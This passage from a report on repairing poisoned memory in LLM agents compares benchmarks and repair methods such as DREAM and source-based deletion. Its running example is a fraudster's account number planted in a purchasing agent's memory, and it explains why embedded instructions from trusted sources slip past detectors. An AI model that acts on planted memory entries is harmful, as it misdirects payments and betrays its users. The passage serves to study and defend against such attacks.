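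$$RC = \frac{2 \cdot ER \cdot UR}{ER + UR} \times RR$$

where $ER$ is the share of bad entries eradicated, $UR$ the usefulness the store retains, and $RR$ how well it resists the bad content coming back. Doing nothing scores zero because $ER = 0$, and wiping the store scores zero because $UR = 0$. A procedure that removed 90% of the bad entries but kept only half the store's usefulness would score at most 0.64.

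The best of the seven procedures in the test deleted every entry whose recorded source was untrusted. Its score of 0.64 matches the earlier 0.64 only by coincidence. It removed four of the five kinds of bad entry, including laundered ones. For the purchasing agent, it would remove m3 only if m3 had inherited the web page's label, since a plain record would list the agent as m3's source.

The fifth kind was an instruction embedded in an otherwise legitimate entry from a trusted source. No automatic procedure removed any of these without also destroying good content. m4 is an entry of this kind, and Munirathinam's recovery tool would quarantine such entries for a person to review. Content detectors from OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored only 0.036 because they look for things like injected commands and leaked passwords, and the planted entries were plausible statements. The test is small, and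 the same developer wrote both the benchmark and the recovery tool.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, used a larger test with 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. Each case planted a bad memory through an ordinary task and later asked the agent to clean up its memory. The request was the same in every case and didn't identify the bad entry. A separate model then compared the store before and after:

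- The removal check asks whether the bad content is gone or neutralised. On average, 86.3% of the successfully poisoned cases passed.
- The preservation check asks whether every genuine memory that the case required is still there in substance. Losing one is enough to fail. Only 62.5% passed.
- Just 56.1% passed both.

In about 30% of the poisoned cases, the agent removed the bad content but damaged something good. In about 6%, it kept the good content but failed to remove the bad content. A benchmark that counted only removals would greatly overstate how well these agents perform repairs.

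The results varied widely between agent programs as well as memory systems. GPT-5.5 with the memory system A-MEM passed both checks in 93% of cases in the agent program OpenClaw, but in only 24% in Hermes. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination of model, memory system and agent program, and their judging model agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. Neither limitation seems likely to explain the 69-point gap. A firm would need to test its own combination instead of relying on a memory system's reputation.

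An agent could also reconstruct a deleted fact from what remains. After-DeleteBench, a test that *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes, measures whether an agent reconstructs the fact, writes it back into memory or recalls it in a later session. The test compares agents that saw the fact before it was deleted with agents that never saw it, which helps distinguish leftover memory from guessing.

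### Repair without lineage

Many stores have no lineage records, and often nobody knows which entry is bad. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DREAM, a system for this situation. DREAM gives each entry a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the entry's similarity score by that weight, so an entry with a weight near zero stays in the store but rarely reaches the agent.

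To find suspicious entries, DREAM adds a little random noise to every entry's vector and calculates how stable the entry is. It treats an entry as suspicious if its stability is well below the average for the store. Two of the stability score's three parts depend only on how far the noise turned the vector, and the third also depends on how close the entry is to the average of the whole store. No part of the score depends on whether evidence supports the entry's content.

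Over repeated rounds, the weight $w_i$ of an entry shrinks by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\, e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad \lambda_i = \lambda_0 (1 + k s_i)(1 - c_i)$$

where $s_i$ is how suspicious the entry is and $c_i$ is how useful and reliable it has seemed in past tasks. Stable entries with a good record gain weight instead.

In tests with GPT-5.4 mini, DREAM cut the success rate of a published attack on a medical-records agent from 100% to 2%. It cut the success rate of a second attack, which uses ordinary-looking queries, from 91% to 2%. The agent's accuracy on normal queries also rose. On a question-answering task, the second attack still succeeded 12% of the time, down from 91%. DREAM used 38% fewer tokens than A-MemGuard.

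These are strong results against the two attacks, but there are two reasons to doubt they would carry over to the fraudster's account number. First, m2 and a genuine notice from Alder would differ only in their digits, so their vectors would be nearly identical. Second, Liu and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of a store is poisoned.

The third reason is that the formula lets a high usefulness score offset suspicion. With $\lambda_0 = 0.4$ and $k = 10$, which gave the best accuracy for the medical agent, a fully suspicious entry with no record of usefulness keeps about 1% of its weight after one round, but one with a usefulness score of 0.9 keeps 64%. Entry m4 could reach that score if the agent used it for several payments that seemed to go through. As the update rule is written, an entry with no suspicion and no record of usefulness keeps only 67% of its weight per round, so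 a genuine but rarely used address like m5 might fade along with the bad entries.

### What each method needs

| Method | Someone must identify a bad entry | Records it needs | Must be able to rerun steps | What happens to m4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided repair | Yes | Complete lineage | Yes, including some tool calls | Stays, unless someone identifies it as bad too |
| MemoRepair | Yes | Complete lineage | Only to rebuild entries | Withdrawn, then perhaps rebuilt from m1 |
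| Deleting by source | No, but someone must list untrusted sources | An accurate source for each entry | No | Stays if its source is "agent" |
| Filtering revoked entries | Yes | A mark that retrieval obeys | No | Stays |
| DREAM | No | A history of usefulness | No | Depends on its vector and its history |

The first requirement, finding the bad entry, may be the hardest to meet. When Alder calls about the unpaid invoice, the firm learns that a payment went to the wrong account, but not which entry caused it. The firm could usually find the entry by removing entries one at a time and rerunning the system, as Ahad and colleagues did, but this takes many runs in a large store.

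Derived entries are easier to find when the false value is distinctive. The firm can search the store for the fraudster's account number, find m2, m3 and m4 without any lineage, and correct m4 by hand. That search would miss the note "Alder banks in Germany" because the note doesn't contain the number. The agent inferred it from the number's first two letters, so only a recorded link to m2 would lead the firm to it.
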